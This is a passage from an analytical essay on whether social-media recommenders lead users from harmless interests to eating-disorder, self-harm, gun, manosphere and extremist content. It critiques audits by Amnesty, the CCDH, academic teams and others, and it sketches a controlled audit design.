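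Amnesty defines the worst content narrowly, so its result is easier to interpret than a count of all videos about mental health. Few people would dispute that a 13-year-old shouldn't be shown information about suicide methods. A video in which a young person talks about wanting to die is harder to classify because it may be a plea for help, but that doesn't make it suitable for a child who is already low.

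Sad and depressive videos are close in subject, so a recommender could move from one to the other simply by matching topics. The later step to suicide is larger, and how much the recommender caused it depends on what the accounts did in between. If a researcher's rule is to watch anything sad, the account will respond to a video about depression or suicidal thoughts just as it does to one about a break-up. Each darker video it watches then gives the recommender a new and more harmful seed.

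A real teenager might do the same, or might watch only the break-up songs. Researchers could test whether those songs are enough by running a second set of accounts that watched them but skipped anything about depression. If suicide videos still appeared, the recommender must have inferred the interest from ordinary sadness. Amnesty's result is evidence that several hours of watching videos about low mood can lead to dangerous material without any search for it. It is weaker evidence that a sad song is enough.

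Amnesty first reported the problem in November 2023, in *Driven into Darkness*. The problem appeared again two years later, so a temporary fault is unlikely to explain it.

### A username about losing weight

In the best-known early test, run in 2022, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that TikTok showed a video about mental health or body image every 39 seconds, a figure that includes recovery videos. The test's comparison between accounts is more interesting. According to The Independent's *TikTok ‘pushing harmful content into teenagers’ feeds’, study says*, the Center opened two accounts in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, all for 13-year-olds. In each country, one account had a female name and the other had a similar name that also referred to losing weight, because earlier research had found that people with body image problems often express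 them in their usernames.

For *Deadly by Design*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate paused on and liked videos about body image, mental health and eating disorders on all eight of their TikTok accounts, then compared what the accounts were shown in the first 30 minutes. The four accounts with weight-loss usernames received three times as much harmful content as the other four, and 12 times as much content about self-harm and suicide. *Deadly by Design* concludes that TikTok had identified these users' vulnerability and taken advantage of it.

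If the username caused the difference, this would be transfer from a fairly harmless signal, since plenty of healthy people want to lose weight. The pairs also had the sort of control that later tests lacked. But two other things could explain the difference. The researchers chose by hand which videos to pause on and knew which accounts they were using, so they might have lingered slightly longer on some videos. TikTok could also have shown one account a self-harm video early on by chance. The researchers would then have liked it, and TikTok would have recommended more videos like it.

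The gap in overall exposure was much smaller. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Deadly by Design* (2022) reports that the vulnerable accounts were shown a video about mental health or body image every 27 seconds, compared with the headline figure of 39 seconds, which is only about 1.4 times as many videos. Self-harm videos were probably a small part of the total, and a ratio between two small numbers can be very large by chance. With four accounts on each side, a single account could have produced much of the 12-fold difference.

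Within 2.6 minutes of joining, one account received content that referred to suicide. Again, this is the fastest time among eight accounts. If each account had received one such video at a random moment in its half-hour, the earliest would have arrived after about 3.3 minutes on average.

TikTok replied that the activity didn't reflect the behaviour or viewing experience of real people. The researchers liked eating disorder videos whenever they appeared, so both kinds of account showed an interest in harmful content. The test gives some evidence of the difference a username makes, but not of what would have happened to an account that liked only exercise videos.

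### Starting with eating disorder content

People vs Big Tech's *TikTok's parental controls fail to protect children* describes how campaigners used TikTok accounts to search first for terms about weight that many teenagers might use, and only then for a term linked directly to anorexia. On another pair of accounts, they searched for words about low mood before searching for self-harm. Even before searching for anything explicit, they found the first videos shown on the weight-loss accounts deeply troubling.

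This is a serious failure of moderation, but search results are different from recommendations. A search engine with no user profile would return the same videos if they matched the search terms. To show transfer, the researchers would need to find such videos in the main feed after the searches and check that they hadn't been there before.

The Center's tests of YouTube started even closer to the harmful content. In the 2024 test, researchers made 100 searches using keywords popular in eating disorder communities, some of which would mean little to anyone outside them. CBS News inaccurately describes the test as showing what a teenage girl would see when watching videos about weight loss, diet or exercise for the first time. The researchers recorded the top ten videos in YouTube's "Up Next" panel each time, which gave them 1,000 recommendations for a 13-year-old American girl. Of these,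 638 were about eating disorders or weight loss. The Center judged 344 to be harmful eating disorder content under YouTube's own policy.

The account's history may have contained an even larger share of harmful videos than the recommendations did, so it is unclear whether YouTube amplified them relative to that history. The result also doesn't show what YouTube would recommend after a video about running.

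The researchers also reported 100 of the harmful videos to YouTube. According to The Independent, the company took no action on 81 of them. It removed 17, age-restricted one and gave another a crisis panel, which directs viewers to support services.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2025) extended the test to the European Union, and in 2026 the group tested the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom again. The published figures appear to conflict, but they cover different places:

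| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK account | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10 |
| Headline figure | 1 in 3 | 1 in 9 |

MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026) gives the headline comparison. Its figure of one in three matches the American result of 344 in 1,000, and its 2026 figure covers all three regions. MyJoyOnline's *YouTube still recommending eating disorder videos to teens, research finds*, a republished BBC article, gives the British figures. If the headline compares the United States in 2024 with three regions in 2026, the British comparison is fairer because it repeats the same experiment in the same country. It shows a slightly smaller fall, 60% instead of about 67%.

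The rates of one in nine and one in ten are not meaningfully different. The British test had only 100 recommendations, so 10 harmful ones are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 17%. The fall from 25 to 10 is harder to attribute to chance. But the 100 recommendations came after just ten starting videos, and videos recommended together tend to be similar, so they provide less information than 100 independent observations would.

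MyJoyOnline describes those ten videos about dieting and body image as "potentially harmful". Eastern Eye's *A year after UK online safety rules, YouTube still recommends eating disorder* only calls them "related to dieting and body image", which makes them sound more innocent. The recommender was mainly continuing an interest in borderline or harmful content, though it did so much less often in 2026 than in 2024.

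Google said its commitment to preventing the spread of harmful content was "steadfast" and that it had removed the videos in the 2026 report. It permits stories of recovery and has introduced expert-curated videos for teenagers who search for subjects like depression. None of the harmful videos in the British test triggered a crisis panel.

Alexandra Johnson, a senior research manager at the Center, sees the fall as a sign that regulation works. YouTube's improvement coincided with new British and European rules. But the American account had similar results in 2026, even though those rules don't protect American users. YouTube may have made the same changes worldwide or improved for other reasons, such as removing more harmful videos without changing how it recommends the rest.

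The tests that started with more harmful content tend to report more precise numbers. The researchers who tested YouTube counted 1,000 recommendations after searching for eating disorder content, while LBC searched for one everyday word and published no count. Because the YouTube test started with eating disorder content, people who quote its figures as evidence that exercise videos lead to eating disorders are misusing them.

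### What real users see

Jazmin Kaur, who was diagnosed with anorexia at 13, told the BBC that "it all started quite innocently", with a wish to get fitter and healthier. Kaur looked for information online and took what social media offered at face value. Some of it helped, but most of the time it made the illness much worse, and by the end the content was extreme. Eating disorders have complex causes, and one person's recollection can't show whether the videos came before the illness or which searches led to them.

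Two larger studies have compared what vulnerable users and other users see. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths et al., 2024) examined more than a million videos that TikTok delivered over a month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. The people with eating disorders received 142% more exercise videos, 335% more dieting videos, and 4,343% more videos that the researchers classed as toxic eating disorder content (about 44 times as many).

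These are real feeds, so TikTok's usual objection about artificial accounts doesn't apply. But the 44-fold figure is a ratio and doesn't measure how common the videos were. If they made up one in 100,000 of the healthy group's videos, a share 44 times as large would still be less than one in 2,000. The smaller differences for exercise and dieting may matter more to someone who watches hundreds of videos a day.

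In the other study, which Reuters reported in October 2025, Meta researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then sampled what the app had shown them over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad, 10.5% of the content was what Meta called "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3% for the others. The researchers said they could not tell whether the content caused the bad feelings or the reverse.

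Neither comparison can separate the recommender's effect from what people look for. The eating disorder videos in somebody's history can arrive in three ways:

total seen = found by searching + recommended because of earlier interest in such videos + recommended because of harmless interests

Only the last of these is transfer from harmless content. Two invented teenagers who each see 45 eating disorder videos in a month could have reached that total very differently:

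| | Found by searching | Recommended because of earlier interest | Recommended because of harmless interests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager who searches | 20 | 25 | 0 | 45 |
| Teenager who watches fitness videos | 0 | 10 | 35 | 45 |

A study that counts only the total can't distinguish the two cases. The platform's records might show which videos came from a search, but removing those videos from the count wouldn't be enough. The first teenager would still have 25 recommendations that appeared only because of the searches, and in a viewing log they would look like the second teenager's 35.

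Illness can also change what people watch. Someone who develops an eating disorder may start to linger on videos about food without ever searching for them. The recommender then shows them more, which might make the illness worse. A comparison between ill and healthy people would find a large gap in what they were recommended, even if the recommender had predicted nothing from the ill people's earlier, harmless viewing. The gap could still reflect a serious harm, because the system would be giving the most dangerous content to the people least able to cope with it.

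Asking people what they have seen has similar limits. Eastern Eye reports that about 90% of people who contact Beat, a British eating disorder charity, say they have encountered harmful content online. They are much more likely than others to have looked for this content or noticed it. Even an accurate survey of all teenagers would measure exposure but not what led to it, because few people could say which earlier clip had caused the recommender to show them a particular video.

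In a British study of looksmaxxing by the Centre for Young Lives, researchers opened accounts posing as a 14-year-old boy, interviewed 11 experts, held discussions with 33 boys and young men aged 13 to 18, and collected anonymous questionnaires, Kids and Youth reports. YouthLink Scotland's *Don't blame life, blame your face* summarises the finding that content can escalate from skincare and gym routines to extreme methods of changing one's appearance. Discussions like these can show how boys understand the trend and why it appeals to them. However, the finding describes a possible route and doesn't measure how many boys take it or how often a recommender starts them on it.

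Researchers could learn more by following teenagers who have not yet seen eating disorder content and recording whether their first such video came from a search, a friend or the feed. This would at least show the order of events. The study would have to be large because most teenagers never develop an eating disorder. If 1% did so during the study, researchers would need to follow 10,000 teenagers to observe about 100 cases.

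## From politics, gaming and self-help to extremist content

In the late 2010s, journalists and campaigners described YouTube as a pipeline to the far right. In the usual account, a young man starts with podcasts about free speech or self-improvement, and recommendations gradually lead him to white supremacists. Some former viewers, such as Caleb Cain, said this had happened to them.

Researchers have much more data on real people for this claim than for the one about eating disorders, because YouTube comments are public and many adults have let researchers record what they watch. These data can show that people moved from milder videos to more extreme ones, but it is harder to find out whether recommendations caused the change.

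### People who comment on YouTube

In the first large study, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) collected more than 72 million comments from 349 channels and sorted the channels into four groups. Alt-right channels promoted white supremacist ideas, such as a state for white people only. Alt-lite channels denied supporting white supremacy but often flirted with its ideas. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was a loose set of academics and podcasters who discussed subjects like race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The fourth group, large media channels such as Vox and Wired, served as a comparison.

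The researchers checked whether people who had commented only on milder channels later commented on Alt-right videos. Among those they could still track, about 12% of people who had commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017 had commented on an Alt-right video by 2018, compared with about 5% of people who had commented only on the media channels.

Tracing Alt-right commenters backwards gives a higher figure. Around 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos. This doesn't mean that 40% of the milder channels' audience moved to the Alt-right, because the Alt-right audience was much smaller and a minority of the milder audience could make up a large part of it.

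Nearly all of the comments seemed to be sincere support, since the researchers read 900 and found only five that criticised the video. But people who followed the three political groups also commented more often than the media audience. This may explain some of the gap between 12% and 5%, because frequent commenters are more likely to show up under any kind of video. People who started with the mildest group, the Intellectual Dark Web, were the least likely to move. About 6% of those who had commented only on its videos in 2017 went on to comment on Alt-right videos, hardly more than in the media audience.

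Ribeiro and colleagues examined the recommender itself by collecting more than 2 million recommendations in mid-2019 and simulating a viewer who clicked on them at random. When this viewer started from an Alt-lite channel and took five steps, it came across an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts by following recommended channels and about once in 2,000 by following recommended videos. YouTube removed its lists of related channels that same year, so the route through recommended channels may have largely closed.

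These recommendations were not personalised, and the researchers avoided strong claims about the recommender's part in the migration. Viewers can also move from one group to the next without a recommender. Joe Rogan interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, who debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer, and a viewer could have followed those guests from channel to channel.

### Records of what people watched

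*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the research company Nielsen's records of desktop browsing by 309,813 American YouTube users from 2016 to 2019, including 21 million video views. In a typical month, about 0.05% of these users watched mainly far-right channels. That share fell slightly after 2016, but far-right videos' share of all watch time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%.

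The researchers checked which page each person had visited immediately before a video:

| Previous page | Far-right videos | Left-leaning videos |
|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 36% | 40% |
| YouTube homepage | 8% | 11% |
| Search | 6% | 10% |
| YouTube channel page | 7% | 3% |
| Outside website | 41% | 34% |
| Other | 2% | 2% |

They concluded that people were about twice as likely to reach a far-right video from somewhere else as from another YouTube video. This understates the recommender's possible role, because YouTube also recommends videos on its homepage. Including the homepage raises the share of far-right views that recommendations might explain from 36% to 44%. The comparable share for left-leaning videos is 51%, so far-right videos still seem to have depended less on recommendations.

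Far-right videos were also spread almost evenly through sessions of at least 20 videos, with slightly more near the start. If recommendations pulled people towards extremes as they watched, these videos should be more common late in a session.

A change that takes months wouldn't show up within a session, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues followed people from month to month. They focused on viewers of "anti-woke" channels, which oppose progressive ideas about race and identity and which critics had called a gateway to the far right. About 2% of people who mainly watched anti-woke channels in one month mainly watched far-right ones in the next, compared with 1% of people who had mainly watched centrist channels. Movement in the opposite direction was more common, with 6% of people who mainly watched far-right channels switching to anti-woke ones.

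A rate of 2% a month adds up, because anyone who faced it for a year would have a 22% chance of moving at least once. But one minute of political viewing in a month was enough to place a person in a group, so some of these moves may have consisted of watching a single video.

Nielsen's records did not include the recommendations people saw and ignored. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used data from a browser extension that 1,181 Americans installed in the second half of 2020. The extension recorded the videos they watched, the recommendations shown beside each video and whether they subscribed to the channel. The researchers used experts' lists to identify extremist channels and "alternative" ones, a broad category in which Joe Rogan's channel accounted for about a fifth of the watch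 time.

Only 6% of participants watched any extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants, about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. Most views came from people who had already chosen to subscribe to at least one channel of the same kind. These subscribers accounted for 85% of views of extremist channels and 93% of views of alternative channels. Pages outside YouTube led to about half of the views of both kinds, which is modestly higher than the figure of about 41% for ordinary channels, although it is often cited as evidence that other websites supply the audience.

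Chen and colleagues then counted how many people had gone down a "rabbit hole", applying four conditions one after another:

| Condition added | Participants remaining |
|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% |
| The video's channel was of a more extreme kind than the previous one | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that kind | 3.0% |

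Only 1.0% of participants reached an extremist channel in this way, but YouTube has so many users that this could still be a lot of people. If the same rate applied to 100 million adults, a million would have followed an unsought recommendation to an extremist channel within about five months.

The last two conditions exclude subscribers because they had asked for such videos. But some may have subscribed after an earlier recommendation, and the study began too late to show this. YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the people most open to radicalisation may already have been radicalised by then.

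Their survey data suggest that interest in this material often comes from attitudes people already hold. In 2018, participants had answered questions about sexism. The researchers' statistical model predicts 0.4 minutes a week of alternative videos for someone with the lowest score for hostile sexism, and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. However, watching YouTube before 2018 could have shaped those answers.

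Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) argue in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* that researchers can't use records of real people to separate the recommender's influence from everything else that draws someone to extreme videos. They also think that test accounts without a viewing history underestimate the problem, since the recommender has nothing on which to base personalised recommendations. They prefer sock puppets that first watch enough videos to build a profile. Researchers can also choose a harmless starting point for these accounts, which the political studies mostly lacked.

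### Gaming videos and real guns

*Dangerous by Design* (2023), by the American watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, had the most harmless starting point. Researchers opened four YouTube accounts for boys, two aged nine and two aged 14. They used each account to watch and like only gaming videos, at least 100 of them, then logged the recommendations on its homepage throughout November 2022. At each age, they used one account to watch 50 of the recommended videos and the other to watch none.

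| Account | Real-gun videos recommended if it watched none | If it watched 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 9 | 34 | 382 |
| Aged 14 | 172 | 1,325 |

Some of these videos were plainly unsuitable for children, such as one explaining how to make a handgun fully automatic, which YouTube's rules prohibit. Others were product reviews. The counts include repeats, and one video of a rifle firing at a replica human skull appeared 22 times on a single account.

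The accounts that watched no recommendations are better evidence of transfer, because gaming was the only interest they had shown. The accounts that did watch recommendations had larger numbers, which received more attention. Among the accounts that watched none, the nine-year-old's received about one gun video a day. YouTube recommended thousands of videos to each account over the month. If that total was at least 2,000, gun videos were at most 1.7% of the nine-year-old's recommendations and 8.6% of the 14-year-old's.

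We don't know how many gun videos an account with no interest in games would have received. A boy who watched only football might also see 34 in a month. The games may have mattered, because the older accounts, which watched mostly shooting games, received five times as many gun videos as the younger ones, which watched games like Roblox and Lego Star Wars. But YouTube may recommend more gun videos to older boys whatever games they watch.

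Both 14-year-old accounts were recommended a clip in which someone playing Grand Theft Auto acts out a school massacre. The clip had received only about 800 views since 2016, so very few people could have watched both it and a video on the playlist. This suggests that the system is more likely to have linked them through similar images or titles than through a shared audience.

The accounts that watched recommended videos received 8 to 11 times as many gun videos as the accounts that didn't. If the 50 videos they watched included gun videos, much of this increase came from the recommender responding to a new interest. Researchers could have tested this by adding an account that watched only recommended gaming videos.

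In June 2024 YouTube announced tighter age limits on some gun videos. Katie Paul, the Project's director, told Fortune (2024) that the real proof would be whether YouTube enforced them. Age limits could keep the worst videos from children even if the recommender still recommended gun videos to viewers of gaming videos. An interest in guns is also very different from an interest in political violence, and the test did not cover extremist ideology.

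### Football, gym tips and the manosphere

In *Recommending Toxicity*, Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024) of Dublin City University looked for ideological content from the manosphere, a loose network of anti-feminist and male-supremacist communities whose best-known figure is the influencer Andrew Tate. They opened ten accounts for boys and young men aged 16 or 18, half on TikTok and half on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. They searched for ordinary interests on four accounts, for manosphere topics on another four, and for nothing on two controls.

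Each account scrolled through eight rounds of 50 recommended videos. Between rounds, the researchers searched once, then watched and liked the top five results. For the four accounts with ordinary interests, the table shows the share of recommendations that the researchers classed as toxic.

| Round | Search just before it | TikTok, 16 | TikTok, 18 | YouTube, 16 | YouTube, 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
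| 1 | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 | Football | 4% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| 3 | Gaming | 12% | 2% | 0% | 70% |
| 4 | Gym tips | 38% | 16% | 8% | 56% |
| 5 | Hot girls | 56% | 46% | 76% | 98% |
| 6 | Men's mental health | 84% | 40% | 80% | 98% |
| 7 | Comedy | 92% | 48% | 80% | 84% |
| 8 | Call of Duty | 88% | 64% | 60% | 72% |

These are huge increases, but besides searching for football, the researchers watched and liked every video that was anti-feminist, racist or otherwise problematic. The recommender was therefore receiving signals of interest in toxic content from the first such video onwards.

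The accounts received few toxic videos before that point. The 16-year-old's YouTube account received none among its first 150 videos, despite searches for football and gaming. The 18-year-old's TikTok account received one. The 18-year-old's YouTube account received three in the first 50, before any search, so an interest in football can't have been the reason. YouTube was apparently showing such videos to new accounts for men of that age, and liking them led to more.

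On TikTok, toxic videos made up 33% of recommendations over the whole test for the accounts with manosphere interests, slightly less than the 37% for the accounts with ordinary interests. This is roughly what one would expect if liking toxic videos mattered much more than the searches. The searches seem to have had more effect on YouTube, where toxic videos made up 71% of recommendations for the manosphere accounts and 52% for the others.

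The control accounts did not engage with any videos, and the round-by-round results cover only the eight accounts that searched. A more useful control account would have searched for football, gaming and gym tips and liked those videos, but skipped anything toxic. A rise in toxic recommendations on that account would have been strong evidence that ordinary male interests lead to manosphere content.

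The label "toxic" also covers a wide range of content. On YouTube, the largest category was "alpha masculinity", which includes videos that promote dominance and emotional stoicism. It made up 32% of recommendations, compared with 24% for videos that attacked or degraded women. Some "alpha masculinity" videos could pass for motivational advice.

That resemblance matters for boys who want help. Baker and colleagues found that toxic videos often carried hashtags such as "motivation" and "mindset", which could lead a content-based model to link them with ordinary self-help. They also write that searching for men's mental health immediately led to recommendations of anti-feminist influencers. On the younger TikTok account, right-wing political videos rose from 6% to 32% of recommendations after that search. More than half of the account's feed was already toxic by then, so a fresh account that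 searched only for mental health would be a fairer test.

### The amplification paradox

Test accounts that follow whatever is recommended often end up with extreme content, but records of real people suggest that recommendations play a small part in leading them to it. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) built a simple model that produces both results.

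The simulation has 600 users, arranged politically from left to right, and 600 items on five topics that range from far left to far right. Each user places a fixed value on every item, which the researchers call its utility. Centrist items have some value to many users, while far-right items have a high value only to the few users on the far right.

The recommender uses collaborative filtering. To score an item for a user, it finds the ten users with the most similar histories and calculates

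score = (sum of the similarities of those who consumed the item) / (sum of all ten similarities)

If a user had only three neighbours, with similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an item that the first and third had consumed would score (0.5 + 0.2) / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.7. The recommender has no information about the item's topic.

In the simulation, all users first make about 60 choices each on average, to give the recommender data to learn from. The simulation then erases one user's history, replaces it with a single item, and follows the user for 20 steps. At each step, the user picks one of 20 recommendations.

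In one version, users pick items at random, like a test account that clicks on everything. Far-left and far-right items become more common in their recommendations whichever item they start with. For users who start with a far-right item, the far-right share rises from about 13% to 17% after 20 steps. Far-right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue (75 of 600), so the final share is only about 1.4 times what chance would produce.

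In the other version, the chance of picking an item is proportional to its value to the user. Suppose three of the 20 recommendations are far-right, and a user values each of those at 0.1 and each of the others at 1. This user would pick a far-right item 0.3 / 17.3 = 1.7% of the time, compared with 15% for someone picking at random. The user's history then fills with other topics, so the recommender matches them with different people and is less likely to suggest far-right items.

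To decide whether the recommender amplifies a topic, the researchers compare it with a world in which users choose freely from the whole catalogue:

baseline share of a topic = value of the topic's items to the user / value of all items to the user

When users followed their preferences, they consumed extreme items less than this baseline on average. By this definition, the recommender reduced the consumption of extreme content, although it would have led a user who clicked at random towards such content.

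The baseline favors the recommender. Nobody can choose from everything on YouTube, and without recommendations most people would never find a niche video they might like. Compared with a list of the most popular videos, the same recommender might well amplify niche topics, including extreme ones.

The users' tastes also never change, so the model can't represent somebody who watches a far-right video out of curiosity and comes to like such videos, which is the possibility that worries people most. Ribeiro and colleagues describe their model as something like an existence proof, since it shows that the two kinds of evidence can be compatible but not that its explanation is correct for YouTube. They did not test how the results depend on the number of items or users.

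An average can also hide a susceptible minority. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, the recommender cuts extreme content from 1% to 0.5% of what 99 of them watch, but raises it from 10% to 40% for the remaining person. The group's average still falls, from 1.1% to 0.9%.

The model does show a weakness in tests like the Dublin one. An account that likes every toxic video behaves like a boy who is already keen on them, which most boys are not. Researchers can imitate ordinary behaviour more closely by giving test accounts preferences, or by using "counterfactual bots" that copy a real person's choices.

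### Conspiracy theories and politics on TikTok

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, used a language model, GPT-4.1, to give their accounts preferences. They used it to classify whether each video matched the account's interest, based on the video's description and a transcript of its audio. The account watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos and skipped the rest after a second or two. On 350 videos labelled by people, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90% of the time.

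The researchers ran 68 accounts through American servers and recorded more than 80,000 different videos. The accounts covered four polarising topics (the flat earth, vaccination, climate change and US politics) and one neutral topic, cooking. On each polarising topic, half the accounts took one side and half took the other, except for four accounts that followed both sides of US politics. Every account started by searching for its topic and watching 25 matching videos for each assigned interest. After a day's wait, it used the For You feed for up to an hour a day. Most accounts did this over 15 days in September 2025, and the four mixed accounts did it over nine days in January 2026.

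The first 32 accounts started with both cooking and a polarising topic. Videos that matched their interests soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all of these were about cooking. After three days, the researchers had the accounts watch another 25 videos on the polarising topic, which had hardly any effect.

Another 32 accounts started with only a polarising topic, though they also watched and liked any cooking videos that TikTok showed them. Over 15 days, each group of eight accounts received very different numbers of videos on its topic:

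| Starting topic | Videos on that topic | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 |
| Vaccination | 126 | 1 |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6 |
| US politics | 5,117 | 43 |

For the first three topics, cooking videos gradually took over the feed. Flat-earth videos increased at first, but cooking began to dominate after five days. But US political videos rose sharply after the first day and remained more common than cooking videos, which levelled off at about a quarter of the feed.

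Popularity alone doesn't explain this, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics are both very popular. TikTok may deliberately limit subjects that attract misinformation. Its search tool sometimes blocked results for climate change queries, which suggests that the company restricts that topic in other ways too.

The accounts' behaviour probably helped cooking videos replace flat-earth videos in their feeds. They liked and bookmarked every recipe they saw, each of which was a signal to recommend more, and cooking videos are plentiful. Someone who watches flat-earth videos and has no interest in cooking might keep receiving flat-earth videos for much longer. The experiment shows that a harmless interest can displace a conspiracy theory from a feed, but it doesn't show that TikTok would remove the conspiracy theory without such an interest.

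The totals also obscure differences between accounts that started on opposite sides of a topic. Accounts that started with videos promoting the flat earth must have received nearly all of the 735 videos on the subject, because those that started with videos debunking it received an average of only eight. Most of those videos supported the theory. The pattern was reversed for vaccination, where accounts that started with anti-vaccine videos received an average of only two videos on the topic. TikTok seems to have diluted vaccine misinformation much more than videos promoting a flat earth, which is arguably better than the reverse.

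Accounts that started with right-wing or left-wing videos on US politics mostly received videos from the same side, and the balance did not shift over time. The four accounts that watched both sides received mostly videos opposing right-wing politics. Their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from −1 (all political videos opposed the right) to 1 (all supported it). If the scale is linear, opposing videos rose from 85% to 90% of the political total. Most of that imbalance was there from the start, and Pecher and colleagues note that events in the United States at the time may have contributed to it.

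This is good evidence that TikTok treats topics differently, so a result for one kind of harmful content may not hold for another. It is less informative about whether recommendations lead from harmless content to extremism, because no account started with cooking alone and the political accounts searched for mainstream subjects like Donald Trump's achievements or failures. The researchers also measured how many political videos appeared and which side they took, but not whether the videos became more extreme.

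### Whether exposure changes opinions

A feed can also favour one political side for reasons that have little to do with a user's interests. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological Twitter feeds of 806 Americans in February 2023. The algorithmic feed gave more prominence to right-leaning accounts, even for Democrats. In a politically balanced subset of 376 people, Elon Musk, the platform's owner, appeared in 179 algorithmic feeds and 94 chronological ones.

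The advantage for right-leaning accounts disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating their posts were, whether Musk had replied to or shared them, and a few other characteristics. Politics may therefore have mattered less than a style of posting that attracts engagement. If so, people could receive more hostile political content without having shown any interest in it, and in a study without a comparison group, this could look like an effect of their other interests.

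Seeing such content doesn't necessarily change anybody's mind. Of the experiments on real users described earlier, only the one on X by Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in political views. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative views, which are not in themselves extremist.

A small average effect could still matter at the extremes. Suppose that opinions follow a bell curve and that an extremist is anyone more than three standard deviations to the conservative side of the average. About 1,350 people in a million would be extremists. If everyone shifted by 0.12 standard deviations in that direction, the number would rise to about 1,990, an increase of nearly half. The experiment on X provides no evidence that people near the extreme shift as much as everyone else, and they might shift more or not at all. It could hardly have detected such an increase in extremists,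 because we would expect about seven among its 4,965 participants without the shift and ten with it.

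## Auditing a platform from outside

Researchers who can't see a recommender's code can still experiment on it by controlling what their test accounts do. Few tests of harmful recommendations have made full use of this control. Many lacked comparison accounts or used accounts that liked harmful videos. Researchers can avoid both problems without the platform's help.

### One audit, step by step

Suppose researchers want to know whether an interest in fitness leads TikTok to recommend videos that promote extreme dieting. They open 40 accounts with the same stated age and country, and use each to scroll through 200 videos to record what TikTok shows a new user. They then pick 20 accounts at random and use each to watch 25 fitness videos (the seed). They use each of the other 20 to watch 25 cooking videos (the control seed). The researchers choose both sets of videos in advance and match them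 for length and popularity, so they differ mainly in subject.

From then on, every account follows the same rule, such as watching videos on its own seed topic to the end and skipping everything else, including anything harmful. All 40 accounts run at the same hours on the same days. Software saves every recommendation in order and separates out advertisements and livestreams. When Mosnar and colleagues audited TikTok's website in early 2025, about one item in four was an advertisement and one in 20 was a livestream.

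People or software then label each video as harmful or not, using a written definition. The labeling should be blind to which account received a video and when, because someone who expects the fitness accounts to get worse videos might judge a borderline clip from one of them more harshly.

The results might look like this:

| Share of recommendations that are harmful | Before the seed | After the seed | Change |
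|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness accounts | 2% | 11% | +9 points |
| Cooking accounts | 2% | 4% | +2 points |

The transfer effect is the difference between the two changes, which statisticians call a difference of differences:

effect = (11 − 2) − (4 − 2) = 7 percentage points

Without the cooking accounts, the researchers would have reported a rise of 9 points. But harmful videos also rose by 2 points for the cooking accounts, perhaps because a dieting trend went viral that week or because TikTok's recommendations had adjusted to users of that age. The calculation assumes that the fitness accounts would have seen the same 2-point rise if they had watched cooking videos instead. This assumption is reasonable because the accounts were assigned to fitness or cooking at random.

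The effect is measured against a control group seeded with cooking videos, so its size depends on that choice of control. If cooking videos crowd out harmful ones, as they seemed to crowd out flat-earth videos in the TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues, they lower the control group's figure and account for part of the 7-point difference. Adding a third group with no seed would test for this.

Comparison with an unseeded group can also show that seeding had the opposite of the expected effect. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether YouTube steers children in Kyrgyzstan towards Russian-language videos. An account that watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons tended to receive fewer videos in Kyrgyz than a new account that had not yet shown any interests.

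### How the accounts respond

How an account responds to recommended videos can affect its later recommendations more than its first searches do. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day, half searched for phrases that express distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for help, such as "mental health advice". Each account watched 14 of the results for 10 to 15 seconds. It then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day, following one of three rules for responding to them, with five accounts for each combination of search and rule. The table gives the average share of videos that the labelling software marked as about mental health.

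| Rule | Searched about distress | Searched for help |
|---|---|---|
| Watch mental health videos for longer, skip the rest | 45% | 45% |
| Watch everything for 6 to 8 seconds | 20% | 16% |
| Skip mental health videos, watch the rest for longer | 13% | 11% |

Changing the rule changed the volume of mental health videos roughly fourfold, while changing the search had little effect on it. The search did affect which videos appeared. Among accounts that watched mental health videos for longer, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had searched about distress received more potentially harmful ones.

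To isolate transfer, an account should give the recommender no sign of interest in harmful videos. But software needs time to work out what a video is about before it can skip it. The language model that controlled these accounts typically took about five seconds, so the accounts spent around seven seconds on every video, even those they were meant to avoid. The recommender might treat seven seconds, nearly half of a 15-second clip, as mild interest.

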